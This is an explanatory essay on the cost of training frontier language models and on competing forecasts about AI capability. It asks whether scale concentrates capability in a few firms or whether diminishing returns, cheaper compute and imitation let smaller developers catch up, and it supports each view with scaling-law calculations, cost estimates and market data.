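# Competing approaches to building AI, and who can afford to build capable systems

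## How capable AI is built today, and what it costs

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which are programs that read and write text and computer code and can work through long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest ones, and they all use roughly the same method. They take a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, and tune those numbers using enormous amounts of data and computation. Successive generations have mostly used more of both. Few organisations can now afford to do this, and researchers disagree about whether that will last. Some expect the method to become cheap enough for universities, smaller firms and poorer countries. Others expect a different method to replace it, and still others think that whoever owns the most computers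 will stay ahead whichever method is used.

### From raw text to a working model

A neural network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares them to knobs. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. Training text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (three English words make about four tokens). Compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens.

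Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have been a little more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, about 13 trillion for GPT-4 in 2023 compared with about 4 billion for GPT-2 four years earlier. The model learns grammar and chemistry without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the next token. Its average error at this task is called the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in modern AI are ways of harnessing this predictor.

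A model trained only to predict text does not necessarily answer questions well. The second stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model by trial and error. Anthropic's models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants at this stage, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). At first, people rewarded the answers they liked. Developers now rely increasingly on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs. The model attempts the task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of what a model knows still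 comes from pretraining.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so pretraining loss is useful but doesn't reflect a large part of what developers now pay for.

The third use of compute is inference, which means running the finished model. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and more steps generally lead to better answers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest for elite high-school students. Accuracy rose in a straight line against both training and inference compute, plotted on a logarithmic scale. As Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025)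 notes, this means that each equal gain in accuracy took a multiple of the previous compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the research on inference, with predictable gains over a wide range and then diminishing returns.

A developer pays for pretraining once, but for inference every time anyone asks a question. OpenAI's computers spent about half of 2025's capacity on research and training and the other half on serving around a billion users, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, and most public figures on the subject come from it.)

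### What ten times more compute buys

Today's method developed in three steps. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that processes all the tokens of a passage in parallel and so makes good use of training chips. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow. Companies could now predict how far loss would fall in a training run much larger than any they had tried. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the 2020 advice on dividing a compute budget, which had favoured very large models. They found that smaller models trained on more text did better with the same amount of compute, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

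The resulting relationship is a scaling law, and its simplest form is:

L(C) = A · C^(−α) + L0

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, and L is the loss that a well-planned run of that size reaches. L0 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The remainder, A · C^(−α), is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. A sets how large it is, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7, values that go back to Hoffmann's work.

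If a developer increases compute tenfold, from 10²⁵ FLOP (around the scale of GPT-4) to 10²⁶, the reducible loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.155), or about 0.70. It falls from 0.143 to 0.100, a 30% reduction, while total loss falls from 1.843 to 1.800, a little over 2%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 87 times the compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods has about 43% more reducible loss.

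That sounds like a poor bargain, and in one sense it is. But small changes in loss have gone with large changes in what models can do. By Forethought's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. Under the formula, each of those jumps roughly halves the reducible loss, and users noticed both. OpenAI's recent disclosures show the same thing on a different scale. On a test set drawn from the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). (These numbers are not comparable with the 1.7 above, because code is easier to predict than general text.)

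The constants also depend on the method and the data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months. More recently, loss at OpenAI has begun to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation group METR, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out an internal model. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If compute had grown at its usual pace and the formula had stayed the same, the line would not have bent like that. Better methods, better data or an unusually large jump in spending must have contributed,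 but we can't tell how much each did from the loss figures alone.

### The price of a frontier model

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI lists an estimate, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

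Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert a run's FLOP into dollars. They divide the FLOP by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour (its peak speed, times the share of that speed it achieves in practice, times 3,600 seconds), then multiply by the hourly rent. They assume a peak of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a pretraining utilisation of 15–35% and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, a run of Grok 4's size would cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. Counting only electricity and hardware wear gives a lower figure. On that basis, Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch's data to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's.

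Grok 4 is more than a year old, so the biggest training runs of late 2026 are probably larger than its run was, though the leading companies rarely publish their compute. A reasonable estimate is that one frontier run today costs about a billion dollars, but this could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

Even that understates the cost of reaching the frontier, because the final run comes after a long period of trial runs, discarded models and data generation. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, hardware 47–67%, and energy only 2–6%. Total budgets have since grown sharply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's bill for computing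 and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Two meanings of "several approaches"

When people predict that AI development will split into several approaches, they may mean either of two quite different things.

Developers can follow the same language-model recipe in different ways. A sparse model sends each token through only part of the network, which cuts the compute per token. A developer can also train a small model on far more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends. This wastes some training compute but makes the finished model cheaper to run. Meta did this with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which was the same size as its Llama 2 predecessor but trained on much more data. A third method, distillation, means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language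 models have become much smaller*, estimated from prices and response speeds that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, against 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, and thought distillation was probably part of the reason. By that estimate, leading models shrank nearly tenfold in about two years while the basic recipe stayed the same.

The other meaning is *replacing* the recipe, and investors have put large sums into it. World models learn to predict how an environment changes, often from video. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to build them and has raised over $1 billion. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised a similar sum for Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from experience alone, without human data. Hybrids that combine a language model with explicit symbolic reasoning have attracted less money. Unreasonable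 Labs, one of the startups in that area, raised $13.5 million. These figures come from the article in Transformer.

The line between a variant of the standard recipe and a replacement for it is sometimes blurry. Reinforcement learning is already the recipe's second stage, where it mostly refines knowledge from pretraining, and Silver proposes making it the source of a system's knowledge. Still, the distinction matters for who can build what. The leading firms can adopt a cheaper variant of their own recipe as easily as anyone else, and then run it on more chips. A replacement could change which resource is scarce. For world models, the scarce resource may be first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much harder to collect than text. Some startups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

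### Who is building, and what counts as capable

"Small developer" covers any builder with a tenth or less of the leaders' compute, and these builders have almost nothing else in common. The largest have about a tenth, which is still a lot of hardware. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, so a tenth would be about 170,000 chips. Chinese developers are the obvious examples of companies near this level, although several have less. Z.ai, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported spending $216 million on research compute over a recent twelve-month period, about 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Similarly, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

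Universities and national laboratories come next. In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the rule above took about 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP, or one eightieth of Grok 4. At Denain and Wu's prices, that run would cost between $8 million and $35 million. They estimate that all the final runs behind Z.ai's releases over a year cost about $27 million, which is in the same range. Z.ai's advantage is that it also spent about seven times that much on experiments and other research.

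For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained a series of models to compare six years of published methods and datasets. They used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, one fifty-millionth of the compute used for Grok 4. By the same conversion, renting the hardware for one such run would cost $12 to $56. A small team can do real research at that price, but it can't come close to training a competitive general-purpose model.

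The strictest standard for "capable" is matching the best model available. Among companies behind the leaders, Chinese ones come closest to meeting it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) judged that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed during 2025, but warned that models were improving faster than the tests used to measure them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both judgements can be true, because a test on which the best models score near the maximum will hide a lag of several months.

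A developer that aims instead for a fixed level of performance, such as that of last year's best model, benefits from waiting. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates that the cost of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. This figure does not cover the cost of training. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

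The least expensive standard to meet is doing one task well. OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech, is several years old and still widely used. *AI's Never Just One Thing* estimates that training Whisper, or comparable models for images and text search, would cost at most a few thousand dollars today. A university can easily meet this standard, and a small team often can too.

Forecasts differ on who will be able to build capable AI. Some people think scale will be decisive. They expect frontier training to become, as Epoch AI put it in 2024, "too expensive for all but the most well-funded organizations", and capability to concentrate in a few firms. Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns will shrink the leaders' advantage until models built on modest budgets perform almost as well. Others expect new methods that need less data or compute to replace current ones, allowing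 builders who are now shut out to compete.

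## The view that scale concentrates capability in a few firms

People who expect AI capability to stay with a few firms usually start from the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation had beaten the alternatives "by a large margin". He attributed this to the falling price of computing. A researcher with a fixed amount of computation does best by building in human knowledge, such as a chess master's rules of thumb. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the hand-built one.

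Sutton gave four examples. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of positions, while many researchers were still trying to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later improved on those methods. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features from data did much better than the edge and shape detectors researchers had designed by hand. Sutton wrote that search and learning are the two techniques that keep improving as computation grows.

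The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), pointing out that AI still relied on human insight. For example, vision networks can recognise an object anywhere in a picture because people designed that property into them. People designed the transformer too, but the designs that lasted were the ones that let researchers use more computation, so the reply limits Sutton's claim without overturning it. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how far the lesson extends beyond problems that resemble search and learning, a harder question that nobody has answered well yet.

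Sutton wrote about methods, though, and made no prediction about companies. Cheaper computing helps everyone, and it lets a university do today what only a large firm could do a few years ago. Even if methods that use more compute win, concluding that the firm with the most compute will win requires further claims about costs, copying and the speed of research.

### Fixed costs and the largest firm

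In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) analyse the market for foundation models, general-purpose models such as GPT-4. They find large economies of scale, mostly because pretraining costs so much up front, and warn that the market could become a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two.

On this view, a developer pays a fixed cost, F, before it sells anything, then a smaller cost, c, for each user it serves. With n users, its average cost per user is F/n + c, which falls as n grows. Two firms that split the market pay F twice to serve the same people.

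The numbers in this table are invented. Both firms charge $60 per user per year, and the last column shows what happens if the smaller firm develops a cheaper model.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm B with a cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Development cost | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of serving one user | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Average cost per user | $40 | $220 | $40 |
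| Profit or loss | $10 billion profit | $8 billion loss | $1 billion profit |

If Firm B tries to match Firm A's model, it needs 250 million users to break even. If it spends a tenth as much, it makes money, provided customers will pay $60 for a weaker model, which they may not. Firm A can double its development budget next year and still break even at the same price. Economists call F an endogenous sunk cost in markets like this, because firms choose to increase it to win customers. A growing market doesn't necessarily make room for more firms, since the leaders spend the extra revenue on raising the standard rivals must meet.

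In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn's (2026) report on its stock-market prospectus, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. It fits an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported by R&D World, that one of Anthropic's models earned a gross margin above 85%. Serving a user costs much more than copying ordinary software, but much less than the user pays.

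Anthropic has benefited from economies of scale, though unevenly. Its revenue grew faster than its total spending on compute, including training. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic brought in less than 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. Anthropic attributed most of the resulting fall in its margin to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

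Firms also have to pay the fixed cost repeatedly. *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. An entrant that raises enough money for only one excellent model would therefore stay competitive for perhaps half a year.

Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of the business. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of their study, describes growing incentives for AI developers to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products. Google already designs its own chips, trains its own models and puts them into Search and Android. It has also invested in Anthropic and is one of its largest suppliers of compute, with a hosting agreement worth at least $121 billion, according to Sacra.

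### Most of the bill comes before the final run

F also includes all the research before the final training run. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training text that models generate) and other development work.

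These shares are rough estimates. For OpenAI, Epoch AI used documents seen by investors and journalists, which listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion as that year's share of a research compute cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. It also estimated the cost of each final training run. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures together give $130 million, and the high figures give $1.2 billion. Even if the run cost $1.2 billion, most of the $5 billion went to other work.

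If a frontier training run now costs about $1 billion and the 2024 ratio still holds, the research programme around it costs about $10 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If half goes to research and training, as in 2025, OpenAI will spend about $25 billion on them that year, more than twice the estimated cost of the programme.

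A follower might avoid much of this cost by waiting to see which ideas work. If so, lagging companies should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax does and Z.ai doesn't. Leaving MiniMax's video models out of the final runs lowers its share to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the research total still includes those models. Three companies are too few to settle whether followers spend differently. But both followers still spend most of their research compute on something other than final runs, so imitation hasn't let them skip the experiments.

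### Why a better method may not help the small

According to the absorption argument, a new method closes the gap between small and large developers only if it helps the small ones much more. Suppose a small developer finds a method that gets ten times as much out of each unit of compute. It catches up with a leader that has ten times as many chips, but once the leader adopts the method, the small developer is behind by a factor of ten again. In the scaling law, multiplying both firms' compute by the same amount leaves their ratio unchanged, so the smaller firm still has about 43% more reducible loss. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) works through this argument for companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute.

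Small developers rarely keep their methods secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed and published a more efficient attention design, MLA, and a reinforcement learning method, GRPO. Academics also routinely publish their work. Researchers change jobs too, and the leading firms pay more. Early-career scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

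Ideas also spread from leading developers to other groups. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it. The team's system scored about 80% on a standard measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and used roughly half the compute. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months. But a laboratory copying the leader has to work out what the leader did and then complete a training run, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Distillation helps more, and Epoch AI guesses that it can shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several but not close it.

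The argument's weak point is its assumption that large firms adopt whatever works. Epoch AI accepts that they may be too cautious, because a failed experiment costs more at their scale, while a shortage of chips leads smaller developers to try riskier ideas. So far the large firms have the better record. The transformer, scaling laws for language models and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. But these are all variants or components of one recipe, and they all work better with more chips. Adding chips would be less help to a large firm adopting a method limited by something else, such as video of physical tasks or time on real robots.

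The argument is also only about how developers rank against each other. A university that uses a better method to match last year's best systems has gained something useful, even if the leading firms have used the same method to extend their lead.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems do part of the research, the firm with the best systems may improve fastest. Its lead could then grow even if the compute gap stayed the same. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI automates its own development, projects that the leading company will devote 35% of its compute to experiments for AI researchers and another 20% to synthetic data. Running the AI researchers would take only 5–10%.

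Some companies are planning for this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a bet on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and as a sign that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the bet fails. That is evidence of what the company expects, and the company may be wrong.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI has started to speed up AI research. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. Such a speed-up could explain this, but so could better data or a jump in spending.

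A laboratory that relies heavily on AI may not be progressing faster than before, because AI's large contribution to each new model may only make up for other improvements getting harder to find.

The speed-up may lag behind the amount of code that AI writes, because most research compute goes to experiments, and a firm that writes experiments twice as fast still has to wait for chips to run them on. This limits the feedback argument, but it does not help small developers, who have fewer chips.

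Rivals can rent most of the leaders' models, so they share part of any speed-up those models provide. But a leader also has sole use of its unreleased models and can run more copies than its rivals can. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged this advantage "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

### What the largest firms are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). For the full year, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total of $720–740 billion is nearly three times what it was two years ago (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely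 in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected the same from the trend.

Not all of this spending buys AI chips. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. The owners also rent out much of their computing capacity. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI analysis, put OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI compute at only 10–15% at the end of 2025. So ownership of computing power is concentrated in the cloud companies, and the leading AI developers compete with many other customers to use it.

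Large AI companies secure computing power with long contracts. According to Sacra, Anthropic had committed by early November to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, of which $70 billion falls due within a year of the end of September. Long contracts matter more when computing power is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them grows three- to fourfold. A university or small firm that needs chips in such a market has to outbid companies with far more revenue.

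A rich entrant would also need time to build capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent up to $30 million of compute almost immediately, but a $3 billion data centre takes one or two years to build. A $300 billion investment would require new chip factories and take four or five years. The same delays should eventually slow the leaders, by about a year for each tenfold increase in investment. That hasn't happened yet, judging by OpenAI's plan to triple its spending this year.

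Cash is another limit. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta, by Fitzgerald's count. They can borrow, but they can't keep increasing spending at this rate unless AI revenue catches up.

### Price competition and imitation

Economists have reasons to doubt that this spending will lead to lasting dominance. One is Bertrand competition, a standard model in which sellers of identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer. In the invented example, that price is $20, and a firm charging it never recovers its $10 billion. Korinek and Vipra themselves describe fierce competition among the leading developers.

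Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. Many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work to whichever has the better model that month. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but it must pay for much of its compute regardless, as Kahn stresses. If demand fell sharply, a leading firm could go from a shortage of chips to a large surplus.

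Defenders of the concentration view reply that price competition destroys profits, and that the firms with the highest average costs, usually the small ones, fail first. A company such as Google can cover losses in AI for years with profits from its other businesses. These replies are plausible, but they depend on the survivors selling something that rivals can't easily match. Prices also remain well above the cost of serving users, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the quarter of the price cuts, so the market is competitive, but not perfectly competitive.

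A second doubt is whether having the most users gives a firm much of an advantage. Gans, in *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, divides the industry into markets for training data, for the data that a model works on, and for its predictions. In his analysis, much depends on whether firms can trade data, because a newcomer could then buy what an incumbent collects from its customers. However, leading developers have little reason to sell records of how people use their models, so newcomers may not be able to buy much of this data.

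Imitation is a more serious problem for the concentration view. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Independent hosts compete to run them cheaply. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built one of its own models on a Chinese open-weight model instead of paying Anthropic for every token. Epoch AI concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage at any fixed level of capability.

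The reply is that the leading firms don't sell a fixed level of capability. Customers move to new models quickly, as Anthropic's revenue shows, and a four-month lead covers much of the period in which a model earns most of its money. Selling the newest model works as long as customers find it worth the extra price. It also leaves older levels of capability open to almost anyone, including developers that could never have reached them first.

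New firms still enter the field. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, an online summary of the economists' paper, notes that their evidence includes an entrant that reached the top in 17 months. That entrant, and the presence of at least three companies close together at the frontier, count against a theory of natural monopoly but fit much better with a theory in which a handful of very rich firms share the lead. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, the best-known latecomer, spent nearly $10 billion on hardware for the second phase of a single computing cluster.

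## The view that diminishing returns let small budgets catch up

Capability could also spread without any change of method. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues accept that the leaders will keep outspending everyone else, but argue that the extra money will buy less and less improvement, while cheaper chips and better algorithms let small budgets achieve more. If they are right, models trained for very little ("meek" models) will eventually perform almost as well as the best.

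### A fixed $1,000 against a growing budget

Suppose two developers each spend $1,000 on a training run. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that buys 10²⁰ FLOP. One developer keeps spending $1,000 on each run, while the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Gundlach and colleagues get that rate by taking the growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022, about fivefold a year, and dividing out the factor of 1.4 that came from better hardware.

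Both developers get 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar each year, and better algorithms make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective. Effective compute, which counts both gains, therefore grows 3.92-fold a year for the small developer (1.4 × 2.8) and 14-fold for the leader (3.92 × 3.57). Putting both into the scaling law and subtracting removes L0, which is the same for both:

Gap(t) = A · C0^(−α) · [3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt)]

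With A = 1070, α = 0.155 and C0 = 10²⁰, the part before the bracket is 0.850, which is the reducible loss both developers start with. The table shows rounded figures for both developers over 15 years.

| Year | Leader's spending on a run | Reducible loss, $1,000 developer | Reducible loss, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
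| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The leader pulls away at first because there is plenty of loss to remove and it removes it faster. After a few years it has little left to remove, and the small developer closes in. The gap is widest at the moment when both losses are falling at the same speed. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time of that peak:

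t* = ln[ ln(g_h · g_a · g_i) / ln(g_h · g_a) ] / (α · ln g_i)

Here g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and the leader's investment. The peak comes at ln(2.639 / 1.366) / (0.155 × 1.273), or 3.3 years. Murray puts it at roughly five years in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article from MIT's business school, but that doesn't match the paper's constants.

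This formula uses the date when the starting budget was enough to train a leading model, not the budget itself. Gundlach and colleagues put that date at 2017 for $1,000, so the gap would have peaked around 2020. According to *AI* (2026), a brief on the paper from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the leaders' advantages may already have peaked.

A bigger fixed budget lowers the peak gap, because the peak is always about 24% of the reducible loss at the start. A university that fixed its budget at $10 million would start with a reducible loss of about 0.20 and never trail by more than about 0.05. A company whose budget grows so that it always has a tenth of the leader's compute reaches each level of loss about ten months after the leader, however long the race goes on.

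The $1,000 developer lags the leader by a growing number of years. In year ten, it reaches the loss that the leader reached a little after year five. So the argument is that the delay will stop mattering, because the leader's improvements in the meantime are so small. Most of the dispute is about whether those improvements are small in any sense that people care about.

### How much depends on the assumptions

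If the leader's spending stops growing after five years, the gap hardly changes, because by then more compute reduces the loss only slightly. But with the much smaller exponent that Kaplan's team estimated in 2020, 0.057, the gap takes nine or ten years to peak instead of three.

Access to better algorithms matters much more. If the small developer got the hardware gains but none of the algorithmic ones, the gap in year ten would be about 0.49 instead of 0.09. Evidence that many algorithmic gains are smaller at small scale is therefore a serious challenge to this view. Leading firms may also keep their methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a July 2026 follow-up from the same research group, argues that secrecy only slows convergence, as long as everyone still benefits from some of the progress. This is mathematically correct, but convergence could take a very long time.

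In the model, the leader also has only about 0.02 of reducible loss left by 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026, although OpenAI measures loss on a different scale, using its own code. Constants fitted in 2022 probably understate how much today's leaders can still gain.

### Running models instead of training them

Most people who want a capable model don't need to train one. The paper's second model describes a user who spends a fixed $10⁻⁸ per token on inference, or one cent per million tokens. The cost of a token depends mainly on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues take the slowest of several estimates of how fast the price of a given level of performance falls, ninefold a year, and assume that the user can afford a model nine times larger each year.

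Under Hoffmann's rule, a model with ten times the parameters also needs ten times the text, so training it takes 100 times the compute. If the model size a user can afford grows ninefold, the compute used to train it therefore grows 81-fold. The paper multiplies this by the 2.8-fold gain from better training algorithms, so the user's effective compute grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader.

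A user who starts with a model that has a thousandth of the leader's effective compute would catch up in about two and a half years. The paper acknowledges that its method counts some algorithmic progress twice. Without the extra factor of 2.8 for the user, catching up would take just under four years, which is still fast. Once the user catches up, the gap is zero, because nobody can run a better model than the best one in existence.

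This result is about access, and it depends on someone else training the large model and selling or releasing it. A firm could keep its best model to itself. Reasoning models also write many tokens for each answer, so a hard task can be expensive even when each token is cheap.

The paper's market data fit the second model better than the first. The paper uses the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, to compare the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. It reports a "remarkable convergence" between them on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. But the gap was widest in 2023–24, which doesn't fit the timing of the training model.

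Testing the training model directly is harder, because companies rarely publish their compute. The paper uses parameter counts instead, and by that measure the gap between small models and the best ones looked constant or growing. It calls the data inconclusive, since parameter counts are available only for open models, and distillation and extra training text can make a small model much better than its size suggests. For models with 7 billion parameters, which the paper counts as leading models around 2023, its formula predicts that the gap will peak in about 2027, so a gap that was still growing in 2025 would neither refute nor support the formula. The best recent evidence for convergence is the short lag of open-weight models, but it mostly concerns companies with budgets thousands of times larger than $1,000. Murray's example, DeepSeek's R1, cost about $6 million to train, by the figure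 in the article.

### What a small gap in loss can hide

Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons to treat loss as a guide to ability. One is that loss has fallen steadily as AI has improved, from 5.16 for a large version of GPT-2 to 4.36 for GPT-3 on one common scale. They also describe an ideal observer who reads human text, sees how much probability each of two models gave to every token, and judges which model predicts better with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens the observer needs is, on average, about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss.

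According to the paper, a perfect judge needs more tokens to tell the models apart as the gap closes. The number rises slowly, from about 13 at the peak gap to about 30, or roughly two dozen words, in year ten. The judge could therefore still pick out the $1,000 model within a sentence or two. Ordinary readers can't see the probabilities and would need much more text.

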